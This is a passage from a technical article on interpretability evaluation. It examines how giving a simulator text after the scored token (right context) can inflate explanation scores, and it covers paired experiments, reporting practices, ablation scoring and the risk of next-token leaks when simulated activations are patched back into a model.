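If the simulator and the subject model use the same tokenizer, as in Choi and colleagues' system, every activation has a matching position in the simulator's input. Otherwise the two tokenizations have to be aligned, and careless alignment can itself cause a leak. For example, the subject model may split "Submissions" into "Sub" and "missions" while the simulator has a single token for the whole word. If a program takes the prediction for "Sub" from that token, the prediction is based on "missions" as well. Token-by-token prompting avoids this because the simulator receives only the string "Sub" and splits it with its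 own tokenizer.

The all-at-once list mostly avoids it too, because each subject token has its own line and its slot comes after the complete token. The exceptions are the merged line breaks mentioned earlier and tab tokens, which can merge with the separators.

Some tokens, often in emoji and less common scripts, contain only part of a character and can't be printed on their own. Printing the complete character at its first token would reveal its later tokens to the simulator. The safe choice is to make one prediction at the character's last token and leave its other tokens out of the score.

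Cutting the text inside a word can also mislead the simulator. When the text stops at "Sub", followed by a line break and a question, the simulator may treat "Sub" as a complete word, such as the name for a sandwich. Nothing in the neuron's input suggests that the word is over. Completing the word would leak later text, so the instructions should instead include a note that the text may stop partway through a word.

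Trimming spaces from the end of the text can remove a whole token. The sixth token of "Submissions are due September 1st" is a single space, and if it is trimmed, the prompt for that token contains the same text as the one for "September". Chen's prompts put each token in angle brackets and explain that any space inside them is part of the token.

### What to report beside a score

A reader needs the following to judge a prefix-only score or compare it with another one:

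- How much text the simulator had at each prediction, with the result of a suffix replacement test if its workings aren't public.
- Whether the explainer had text after the activating token, and whether any scoring windows were among its excerpts. Chen found that in delphi, EleutherAI's pipeline, 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature had also gone to the explainer.
- The exact simulator and prompt, the scale, and whether the predictions are expected values or single answers.
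- The length of the windows, where the peaks fall, how many windows are random, how much earlier text the simulator had, and whether the subject model had its beginning-of-text marker.
- How many positions count towards the score, how the program sampled and weighted them, and which tokens it left out.
- How many replies or sequences failed, and whether the program dropped them or recorded zeros.
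- The score with explanations shuffled between neurons.
- The best score that a rule can reach on the same windows without the explanation, such as always predicting activity at one position or in the first few sequences. In OpenAI's release, each neuron's five top-activating sequences come first, and a rule that marks only those five scores 0.227, more than GPT-4's 0.160.
- The within-sequence correlation $r_w$, as well as the pooled score.

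## Measuring how much the leak changes scores

In the only direct measurement published so far, right context made almost no difference to the average score. In an October 2026 preprint, Chen used Jev, the commercial scorer, to score the explanations of 100 GPT-2 XL neurons twice on the same test texts, once with the whole sequence and once with only the prefix of each token. The mean score was 0.185 with the whole sequence and 0.182 with the prefix.

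### The paired result

Neurons differ far more from one another than any one of them is likely to change between runs, so the useful quantity is the change for each neuron. Subtracting the full-context score from the prefix-only score gives a mean change of -0.0023, with a standard error that is also 0.0023. An approximate 95% interval for the mean change is

$$-0.0023 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0023 = (-0.0068,\; 0.0022),$$

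or about -0.007 to 0.002. For neurons like these, then, right context might add as much as 0.007 to Jev's average score, which is less than 4% of it, or lower it by 0.002. The neurons split almost evenly, with 51 scoring higher on the prefix and 49 scoring lower.

An average shift of this size is too small to reverse the differences that Lee et al. (0.04) and Choi et al. (0.06) reported, if their simulators respond to later text as Jev does. The shift is also small given how much text the cut removed. In a 64-token excerpt, a token has an average of 31.5 tokens after it, half of the other 63.

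Jev's predictions did change somewhat. The median correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.95. When Chen scored identical inputs twice in another experiment, the correlations were 0.995 and 0.997, so noise in Jev probably doesn't account for the whole difference. (That experiment used SAE features and other texts, so the comparison is loose.)

A correlation of 0.95 sounds like a guarantee that the scores will be close, but it isn't one. If one set of predictions has a score of $r$ and correlates with a second set at $\rho$, the second set's score can be anywhere in the range

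$$r\rho \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.185$ and $\rho = 0.95$, that range runs from -0.13 to 0.48. About a tenth of the variation in one set of predictions is not shared with the other. That is easily enough to change a score this low if the unshared part is correlated with the neuron's activations, but the paired scores show that it mostly wasn't.

### What an average over 100 neurons can hide

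Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{100}$ gives a rough measure of how much individual neurons' scores changed, a standard deviation of 0.023. Changes of about 0.02 on nearly every neuron would produce this figure, but so would large changes on a few neurons. If four neurons lost 0.1 each, two gained 0.1 each and the others barely changed, the mean change would be -0.002 with a standard error of about 0.0025, almost exactly what Chen found.

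The leak's effect on scores should depend on the neuron and the explanation, so the mean change could understate how much individual scores change. Right context could greatly raise the scores of a few explanations, such as "words followed by 'from'", while lowering others, and these changes would partly cancel in the mean. Chen doesn't give separate results for late layers or next-token neurons, where large changes seem most likely.

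The explanations in this experiment were also mostly poor. GPT-4's published simulations have a median score of only 0.099 on the 400 neurons from which the 100 came. If an explanation gives little information about when a neuron fires, it probably doesn't matter much whether the simulator applies it to half of the text or all of it. In the earlier worked examples, right context moved scores by 0.3 or more, and all the explanations were precise enough to score well under at least one protocol. The experiment provides little evidence about explanations like these, which are the ones people are most likely to rely on.

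The experiment also doesn't test the explainer's leak. Both runs used the same explanations, so any later words that had entered an explanation were present in both. Because each neuron had only one explanation, the experiment can't show whether the leak changes which candidate scores highest. A typical change of 0.02 could matter when two candidates are nearly tied.

SAE features might behave differently, partly because of how pipelines cut their windows. When a window is cropped, right context can sometimes make up for the missing earlier text. That could not happen here, because Jev had the neuron's complete input even in the prefix-only run.

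It is unclear how far the result applies to chat models. Jev answers a separate question about each token, whereas a chat model that writes all the activations in one reply may let the meaning of the complete sentence affect every number. Chen didn't run a current closed chat model as a simulator.

All of this evidence comes from a single-author preprint about one closed scorer, whose architecture and training data are not public. Chen planned the prefix check and wrote down its decision rule before running it, which makes it less likely that Chen chose the analysis to suit the results, but an independent replication would be better. Chen promises to release the code and saved outputs on publication. Chen also tried two open models of the same general type as Jev, but they scored about zero on the 400 neurons. They did no better than with shuffled explanations, so they weren't using the explanations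 and couldn't have shown a leak.

### Cropping as a yardstick

Other choices in a scoring pipeline can change scores by far more than 0.002. The clearest case in Chen's paper is the middle-token rule, which scores 0.732 on Neuronpedia's centred snippets.

It isn't hard to see why the rule does so well. Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that are in the middle of a window, $\mu_c$ the mean activation at those tokens, $\mu_o$ the mean at all others, and $\sigma_a$ the standard deviation over all tokens. The rule's score is

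$$r = \frac{(\mu_c - \mu_o)\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}{\sigma_a}.$$

Neuronpedia's stored runs have 20 active snippets and 5 inactive ones for each feature, nearly all 17 tokens long. If the activation is 1 at the middle token of each active snippet and 0 everywhere else, then $\pi = 1/17$, $\mu_c = 0.8$, $\mu_o = 0$ and $\sigma_a = 0.212$. The formula, which doesn't depend on the explanation, then gives the rule a score of 0.89. The rule scores lower on real features because their peaks vary in height and neighbouring tokens are often active too.

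Jev scored lower than this rule on the snippets. Across 49 features, its mean was 0.478 on the snippets and 0.331 on Chen's random-offset windows. We can't attribute all of this 0.147 difference to centring, because the windows also differ in length and in how many are inactive. But the difference between test sets is more than 60 times as large as the change from removing right context.

Centring could also make right context more useful than it was in the 100-neuron experiment. A simulator can identify the middle token from the whole snippet but not from the prefix alone, unless every snippet has the same length and the simulator has learned the position from enough examples. Knowing the middle position doesn't help on OpenAI's excerpts, where the middle-token rule scores only 0.004. It would be worth repeating the prefix experiment on centred snippets before assuming that the leak is harmless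 there.

### Jev compared with GPT-4

Chen ran the prefix experiment because the two simulators in an earlier comparison had different amounts of text. Across all 400 neurons, using GPT-4's explanations and the same sequences, Jev scored 0.197 and GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Jev scored higher on 256 neurons, and the mean difference was 0.037 with a standard error of 0.006. When the explanations were shuffled between neurons, Jev's score fell to 0.017.

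Jev's lead over GPT-4 might have come from the right context, since Jev had the whole sequence and GPT-4 had only the prefix. The lead therefore doesn't establish that Jev is the better simulator.

The prefix experiment makes that unlikely, since removing the right context lowered Jev's score by only 0.002 on average. If the drop is the same for the other 300 neurons, Jev's lead with equal access would be about 0.035. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a rough interval of 0.022 to 0.048. They aren't quite independent, because the 100 neurons are among the 400.

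The direct comparison is much less conclusive. On the 100 neurons, prefix-only Jev led GPT-4 by 0.018 with a standard error of 0.012, giving an interval of about -0.005 to 0.041. It was ahead on 58 neurons, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Full-context Jev didn't have a significant lead on these neurons either (p = 0.76), so the lack of significance is probably due to the smaller sample and not the missing text. Running the prefix-only version on the other 300 neurons would halve the standard error and probably settle the question.

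The makeup of Jev's lead is another reason to want that run. About 0.027 of the 0.037 comes from predicting which sequences are active overall, and only 0.010 from picking out the right tokens within them. Jev's predictions also differ more between sequences than GPT-4's do. We would expect this from a simulator with access to the whole text, because it can raise or lower its predictions from the first token onwards depending on whether the text fits the explanation. A prefix-only simulator can't do this until it reaches the relevant words. The small average loss suggests that Jev doesn't gain much this way, but Chen gives the split only for the full-context run, so we can't check.

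Whether Jev is ahead of GPT-4 depends on the measure. In rank correlation, which uses only the order of the activations and predictions, GPT-4 averages 0.083 and Jev 0.074, a difference that is not quite significant (p = 0.051). Jev may also have trained on OpenAI's data, which Bills and colleagues released in 2023. None of these complications affects the comparison of Jev with itself, so that comparison is better evidence about the leak.

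### Other ablations from 2025 and 2026

No other experiment from these two years seems to have varied only the right context. Neither *NeuronScope* nor van der Ben and colleagues tested its effect.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) is closer in method, although it studies language models that predict a classifier's outputs rather than a neuron's activations. It compares pairs of prompt formats, matching the dataset, model, explanation method and other experimental factors. In one comparison, the prompts differ only in whether they explicitly tell the simulator to reproduce another classifier's predictions. A test of right-context leakage needs the same kind of matching.

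### Why OpenAI's simulators are a poor test

Scoring the same explanations with OpenAI's all-at-once and logprob-free simulators and subtracting the scores doesn't isolate the effect of the leak. All-at-once simulation is prefix-only and logprob-free simulation isn't, but the two also have different instructions and default worked examples, and the all-at-once simulator returns a weighted average while the logprob-free one writes a single number. Only the logprob-free simulator has its own earlier answers in context, so a mistake near the start can affect the rest of its list. The underlying model may differ too, because a chat model that doesn't return log-probabilities for its prompt can't do all-at-once simulation.

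The zeros that the logprob-free simulator records for failed replies could swamp the leak by themselves. Take ten sequences of 64 tokens, five of which contain one active token each, and a simulator that gets every token right. If one reply fails on an active sequence, the simulator marks only four of the five active tokens, and the formula used for the earlier examples gives

$$r = \frac{640 \cdot 4 - 5 \cdot 4}{\sqrt{5 \cdot 635 \cdot 4 \cdot 636}} = 0.89.$$

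One failure in ten lowered the score by 0.11, more than forty times the average change that Chen measured. A weaker simulator's score would fall by less, but a similar proportional drop from a score of 0.185 would still be 0.02.

It is better to use one method and vary only the right context. With an open model, one can run all-at-once simulation twice, once with the scored window printed above the list and once with an unrelated window of the same length. The output format, worked examples and prompt length then stay the same. For a closed chat model, token-by-token prompts work if both versions mark the scored token and only one includes the text after it.

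If a simulator does worse with the later text, these pairs don't show whether it misuses what the text says or is just distracted by the extra words. A third version, with the real continuation replaced by one from another document, would help to separate these two explanations.

### A two-by-two experiment

To measure both leaks, an experiment has to vary the explainer's text as well as the simulator's. Each neuron gets one explanation from whole excerpts and another from the same excerpts cut off at the active token. The simulator then scores each explanation with the prefix and with the whole text, which makes four mean scores:

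| | Simulator has the prefix | Simulator has the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer has cut excerpts | $S_{PP}$ | $S_{PF}$ |
| Explainer has whole excerpts | $S_{FP}$ | $S_{FF}$ |

The first subscript is for the explainer and the second for the simulator. Chen compared the two scores in the bottom row and found $S_{FF} - S_{FP} = 0.0023$. The difference $S_{FP} - S_{PP}$ shows whether right context helps the explainer when the scoring is fair. A negative value would mean that the later words mislead it.

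The four scores together can also show whether the leaks reinforce each other:

$$(S_{FF} - S_{FP}) - (S_{PF} - S_{PP}).$$

This is positive if a full-context simulator favours explanations written from whole excerpts. Suppose that, for the invented verb neuron from earlier, the explainer writes "words followed by 'from'" when it has whole excerpts and "verbs of leaving or taking" when it has cut ones. Using the earlier scores, $S_{FF}$ is 0.70, $S_{FP}$ is 0.32, and both $S_{PF}$ and $S_{PP}$ are 0.59. Comparing only a pipeline with both leaks and a pipeline with neither gives 0.70 against 0.59, which would suggest that right context improves explanations. With fair scoring, where the simulator has no right context, the explanation written from whole excerpts scores 0.27 lower than the one written from cut excerpts.

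All four conditions should use the same scoring texts. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the examples, consistent differences between features accounted for essentially none of the variance in simulation scores on either of the two models they tested, so a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on another. When they reworded the explanations instead, those differences accounted for 86% of the variance on one model and 93% on the other. Using new texts for each condition would therefore add noise far larger than the leak's likely effect. Repeating the whole experiment on a second set of texts would show whether the result depends on which texts were drawn.

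The cut excerpts should also keep the same amount of earlier text as the whole ones, because adding more to fill the freed space would change the left context as well as the right.

Each condition needs a control with explanations shuffled among neurons. Later text might help a simulator predict where neurons in general tend to fire, regardless of the explanation, which would raise the shuffled scores too. Shuffling within a layer is safer because it keeps general differences between early and late layers from making the wrong explanations look unusually bad.

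The number of neurons depends on how finely one wants to split the results. If the change in a single neuron's score has a standard deviation of 0.023, as with Jev, and the changes in the two rows of the table are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.033. Detecting an average difference of 0.01 with 80% power then takes

$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.033}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 85$$

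neurons. Splitting GPT-2 XL's 48 layers into six groups, with 85 neurons in each, takes about 510. The comparison between explainers would need more, or several explanations per neuron, because two runs of the same explainer already produce different wording.

The sample should deliberately include next-token neurons, which can be found from the weights by looking for neurons with a large effect on the logits of a few tokens. It should also include neurons whose explanations score at least 0.8, to test whether the leak matters more for explanations that seem good. OpenAI's release has over 1,000 of these, which is enough for the test. They should be scored again on new texts, because some will have reached 0.8 partly by luck and would score lower on a second test whether or not the simulator saw the right context.

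This doesn't take much compute with an open model. Ten windows, four conditions and a shuffled control for each come to 80 passes per neuron, or about 41,000 for 510 neurons. At the speed of Chen's Llama simulator, that would take around eight hours on one GPU. The longer prompts and writing the explanations would add to this.

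## When simulated activations are put back into the model

A correlation score measures how closely simulated activations follow the true ones, but not whether the remaining errors affect the subject model's output. To test this, researchers run the model with the simulated values in place of the neuron's own and compare its output with the original. Interventions of this general kind have been the usual way to verify an explanation for most of the field's short history, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Right context can distort the results most in these tests, because the model's output at each token is a prediction of the next token, and a simulator that has the whole text already has that next token in its prompt.

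### The ablation score

Bills and colleagues called their version ablation scoring. Write $m(x)$ for the subject model's next-token probabilities at every position of a text $x$, $s(x)$ for the simulated activations of neuron $n$, and $\mu$ for the neuron's mean activation over all tokens. Atkinson and Feucht give the score as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\left(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\right)\right]}.$$

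JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and AvgJSD is its average over the positions in the text. The numerator is the disturbance from using simulated values, and the denominator is the disturbance from fixing the neuron at its mean. A perfect simulation scores 1, predicting the mean everywhere scores 0, and a more disruptive simulation scores below 0.

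Correlation ignores the simulator's scale, but a value put back into the model has to be in the neuron's own units, so the simulated activation $\hat{a}_t$ is rescaled to $c\,\hat{a}_t + d$. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Bills and colleagues calculated $c$ and $d$ from the correlation between simulated and true activations. *Linear Explanations* adapts the test to image models and finds the constants by optimization instead, which gives noticeably higher scores but takes more computation.

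Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard but too expensive for routine use. They report that Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation scoring because they found it a reasonable proxy. *Linear Explanations* found a clear quadratic relationship between ablation and correlation scores on its image model.

A short calculation suggests why the relationship should be quadratic. With the best choice of $c$ and $d$, simulated activations that correlate with the true ones at $r$ have a mean squared error of $(1-r^2)\,\sigma_a^2$. Fixing the neuron at its mean gives an error of $\sigma_a^2$. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows with the square of the change. If an error of a given size matters equally at every token, then

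$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \frac{(1-r^2)\,\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2} = r^2.$$

The image version measures the absolute change in loss, which grows in proportion to the error rather than its square, so the same reasoning gives a score of about $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$. For the paper's best method, the average correlation of 0.377 gives a predicted ablation score of 0.074, close to the reported average of 0.073.

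A correlation of 0.2 therefore translates into an ablation score of only about 0.04. This fits with *Linear Explanations*, which reports that most of OpenAI's explanations scored very close to 0 on random text. Explanations based on peak activations may also miss most of what a neuron does. In the image model ResNet-50, the 0.2% of images that activate a neuron most account for about 1.5% of its total effect on the output. Huang and colleagues used a different kind of intervention on OpenAI's neurons and found little to no evidence that the neurons play the causal role their explanations suggest.

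### The next token in its own prediction

In correlation scoring, leaked text can change the score but not the subject model's behaviour. In ablation scoring, the subject model uses the simulated activation at token $t$ to compute the probabilities for token $t+1$. If the simulator had token $t+1$ in its prompt, the activation can carry information about that token into the subject model's prediction of it.

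In a simplified example, a neuron fires on "escaped" and promotes "from" as the next word. Ten documents begin "The prisoners escaped". Six continue with "from" and four with "through", which are the only possible continuations. The prefix is the same in all ten documents, so the neuron's activation on "escaped" is too. That activation is 5, which adds 2 to the logit of "from", and the model gives "from" a probability of 0.6. Without the neuron, that probability would be 0.17.

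The explanation is "words followed by 'from'". A full-context simulator predicts 5 in the six documents where "from" comes next and 0 in the other four. A prefix-only simulator has to make the same prediction in all ten. If it estimates a 60% chance that "from" will follow, its average prediction is 3. The neuron is inactive almost everywhere else, so its mean activation is close to 0.

The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually came next. Lower is better.

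| Source of the activation | Value before "from" | Value before "through" | Loss (nats) | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron itself | 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Prefix-only simulator | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Full-context simulator | 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Mean activation | 0 | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |

The full-context simulator is wrong about the neuron in four documents out of ten, yet the patched model has a much lower loss than the original because the neuron's push towards "from" disappears exactly where "from" would have been the wrong prediction. Anyone judging by loss alone would conclude that the explanation is better than the neuron.

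No model could achieve a loss this low by predicting from the prefix alone. The true frequency is six in ten, so the lowest average loss possible from the prefix is 0.67. The patched model gives "from" a probability of 0.60 when "from" comes next, and "through" a probability of 0.83 when "through" comes next. These add up to 1.43, but if the model predicted before the next word was available, they could add up to at most 1. On real text the original model is not perfectly calibrated, so a loss below the original's strongly suggests a leak but doesn't prove one.

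The ablation score ranks the two simulators in the opposite order because it compares the patched model's predictions with the original model's, not with the actual text. In the four documents that continue with "through", the original model gave that word a probability of 0.40. Patching that raises the probability to 0.83 improves the prediction, but the ablation score treats the change as an error.

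This makes ablation scoring less vulnerable to leakage than loss, but leakage can still affect it. If the prefix-only simulator had missed the pattern and predicted 0 every time, it would have scored 0, while the full-context simulator would still have scored 0.60. As in correlation scoring, the full-context simulator can use the next word as a clue to when the neuron fires.

*Linear Explanations* uses the absolute change in loss for images, a compromise that works less well here. It counts an improvement as an error, but it still measures the probability of the word that actually came next. In this example, it gives the full-context simulator 0.72 and the prefix-only simulator 0.62.

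Hiding only token $t+1$ from the simulator when it predicts the activation at $t$ would not solve the problem, because ablation scoring replaces the neuron's activation at every position and attention in later layers carries information forward from earlier positions. In "prisoners escaped from", a simulated activation at "prisoners" that reflects the word "from" can still affect the model's prediction of that word at "escaped".

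A single neuron that promotes one word can leak only limited information about the next token. If simulated values replace a whole layer, thousands of units can each promote different words, and together they could come close to identifying the next token. The small average effect that Chen measured on correlation scores is weak evidence against this. Two simulators can correlate equally well with the true activations while only one makes errors that depend on the next token, and those are the errors that lower the loss.

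### Rewriting a layer in natural language

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tried to replace a whole layer. If people understood every unit of a layer, a language model given only the written explanations should be able to replace that layer.

The researchers first trained a sparse transcoder to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Theirs has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at any token. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature. Llama 3 8B Instruct, acting as the simulator, then rated how active each feature should be on a token, and the program took the expected value of the rating, as OpenAI's does.

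The simulator's raw predictions were far too high because it gave positive values to many inactive features. Paulo and Belrose corrected this with quantile normalization, which keeps the order of a feature's predictions but changes their values to match the distribution of its true activations. They then kept the 32 largest values at each token, passed them through the rest of the transcoder, and measured the model's loss on 10,000 prompts, which required 327 million separate predictions.

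The team modified its pipeline to predict activations only on the last token of a sequence. The simulator judged how strongly that token, set between markers in the prompt, fit the explanation. The prompt contained no text after the scored token, so it did not include the word that Pythia had to predict next.

The explainer may well have had later text in its examples, but an explanation written in advance can't contain the particular word that follows in a new prompt.

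The results were poor:

- The original model's loss was 3.19 nats per token, with an uncertainty of 0.09. This corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 4%.
- Replacing the MLP with the transcoder, with its true activations, raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on about 25% of the data.
- Simulating all of the transcoder's features raised it to that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero did about the same damage.
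- Without quantile normalization, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

The paper shows the increases in nats only in a bar chart. Each bar is the median absolute difference in loss, which the team chose because a few prompts had extreme values. This measure would be a bad way to look for a leak, because an absolute difference treats a fall in loss like a rise. If a leak made the patched model better than the original, the improvement would appear as a larger error.

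The simulator received only the prefix, so the result is a fair test of the explanations and the simulator together. Right context didn't inflate the result or hide performance worse than the zero baseline. The lack of later text doesn't explain the failure either, because the features were also computed without it. If someone repeated the experiment with whole documents in the prompt and beat the zero baseline, the improvement could come entirely from the simulator's access to the next token.

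Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that are too broad. On average, the simulator correctly identified about 80% of inactive features as inactive. With 32,768 features, the other 20% are roughly 6,500 false positives per token, compared with 32 features that are active. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would leave about 330 false positives. Normalization sets most false positives to zero, but it also removes many correct predictions.

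One variant did beat the zero baseline. It normalized the predictions to the distribution of true activations on the test prompts, instead of on a separate sample of 10 million tokens. This also gives the simulator information about the true activations, but only how often and how strongly each feature fires, not where. Paulo and Belrose expect that a larger calibration sample would bring a similar improvement without using the test activations, but they didn't have the resources to check.

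EleutherAI reports a related experiment on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a larger model. The simulator was again prefix-only, because it predicted activations only on the last token. It found fewer than half of the active features and correctly identified 90% of the inactive ones. Because the SAE has 131,000 features and only about 50 are active at a time, the remaining 10% amounts to about 13,000 false alarms. EleutherAI estimates that coherent text would require correctly identifying at least 99.9% of the inactive features.

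This experiment records both the loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Reporting both is good practice for any test of this kind. If a change in the simulator lowers the loss but moves the output further from the original's, an obvious possible cause is that information about the next token has leaked into the simulated activations.

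Some errors also affect the divergence more than others. When EleutherAI kept only the strongest 20% of the truly active features, the divergence was of the same order as with all of them. But when the simulator missed some of the strongest features, the divergence could exceed 10 nats, even if it had found more than half of the active ones. That was in an easier version of the task, where the simulator judged only active features and didn't have to predict their values.

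### Keeping the forward pass causal

When a simulator's predictions replace real activations during a forward pass (one run of the model over a text), the simulator must predict each activation using only the text up to and including that token. A mild leak may be tolerable in correlation scoring if someone has measured it, but here it changes what the experiment tests, because the patched model no longer predicts the next token from only the text before it.

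Small programming errors become serious for the same reason. Cutting the text one token too late, or misaligning the two models' tokens, normally gives the simulator a little extra context. When the simulated activations are used in a forward pass, that extra context includes the token the model has to predict.

You can apply the suffix replacement test to the patched model by comparing its next-token probabilities at $t$ instead of the simulated activation there. This also covers leaks through earlier positions, which checking only the simulated activation at $t$ would miss.

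The simulator doesn't have to be a language model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes SAE features by short token patterns with wildcards. Each pattern is built from the shortest text leading up to an activation that is still enough to trigger the feature, so it uses no text after the activation. Putting activations simulated from these patterns into GPT-2 small gave a lower loss than explaining the model by pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger, sparser autoencoders did better. The patterns can express only very simple rules, but they take little enough compute to run on a lot of text.

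Natural language autoencoders, a newer approach, use one model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct it from the description. The first model receives activations instead of text, so its input depends only on the prefix as long as none of the activations come from later positions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that meets this condition because it reads 12 consecutive activations and reconstructs the last.

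That version recovered about 0.8 of the variance in the activations, but its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens and no description recovered 0.64. The paper does not treat the copying as a major problem at present. For simulators, the result suggests also putting activations into the model that were simulated from the prefix with no explanation or a shuffled one. This control is useful because restricting a simulator to the prefix rules out help from the next token but doesn't show that the explanation helped.

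Generating new text with the patched model exposes a leaky simulator. The next token doesn't exist until the model predicts it, so the simulator has no right context to use and loses any advantage that context gave it on existing documents.
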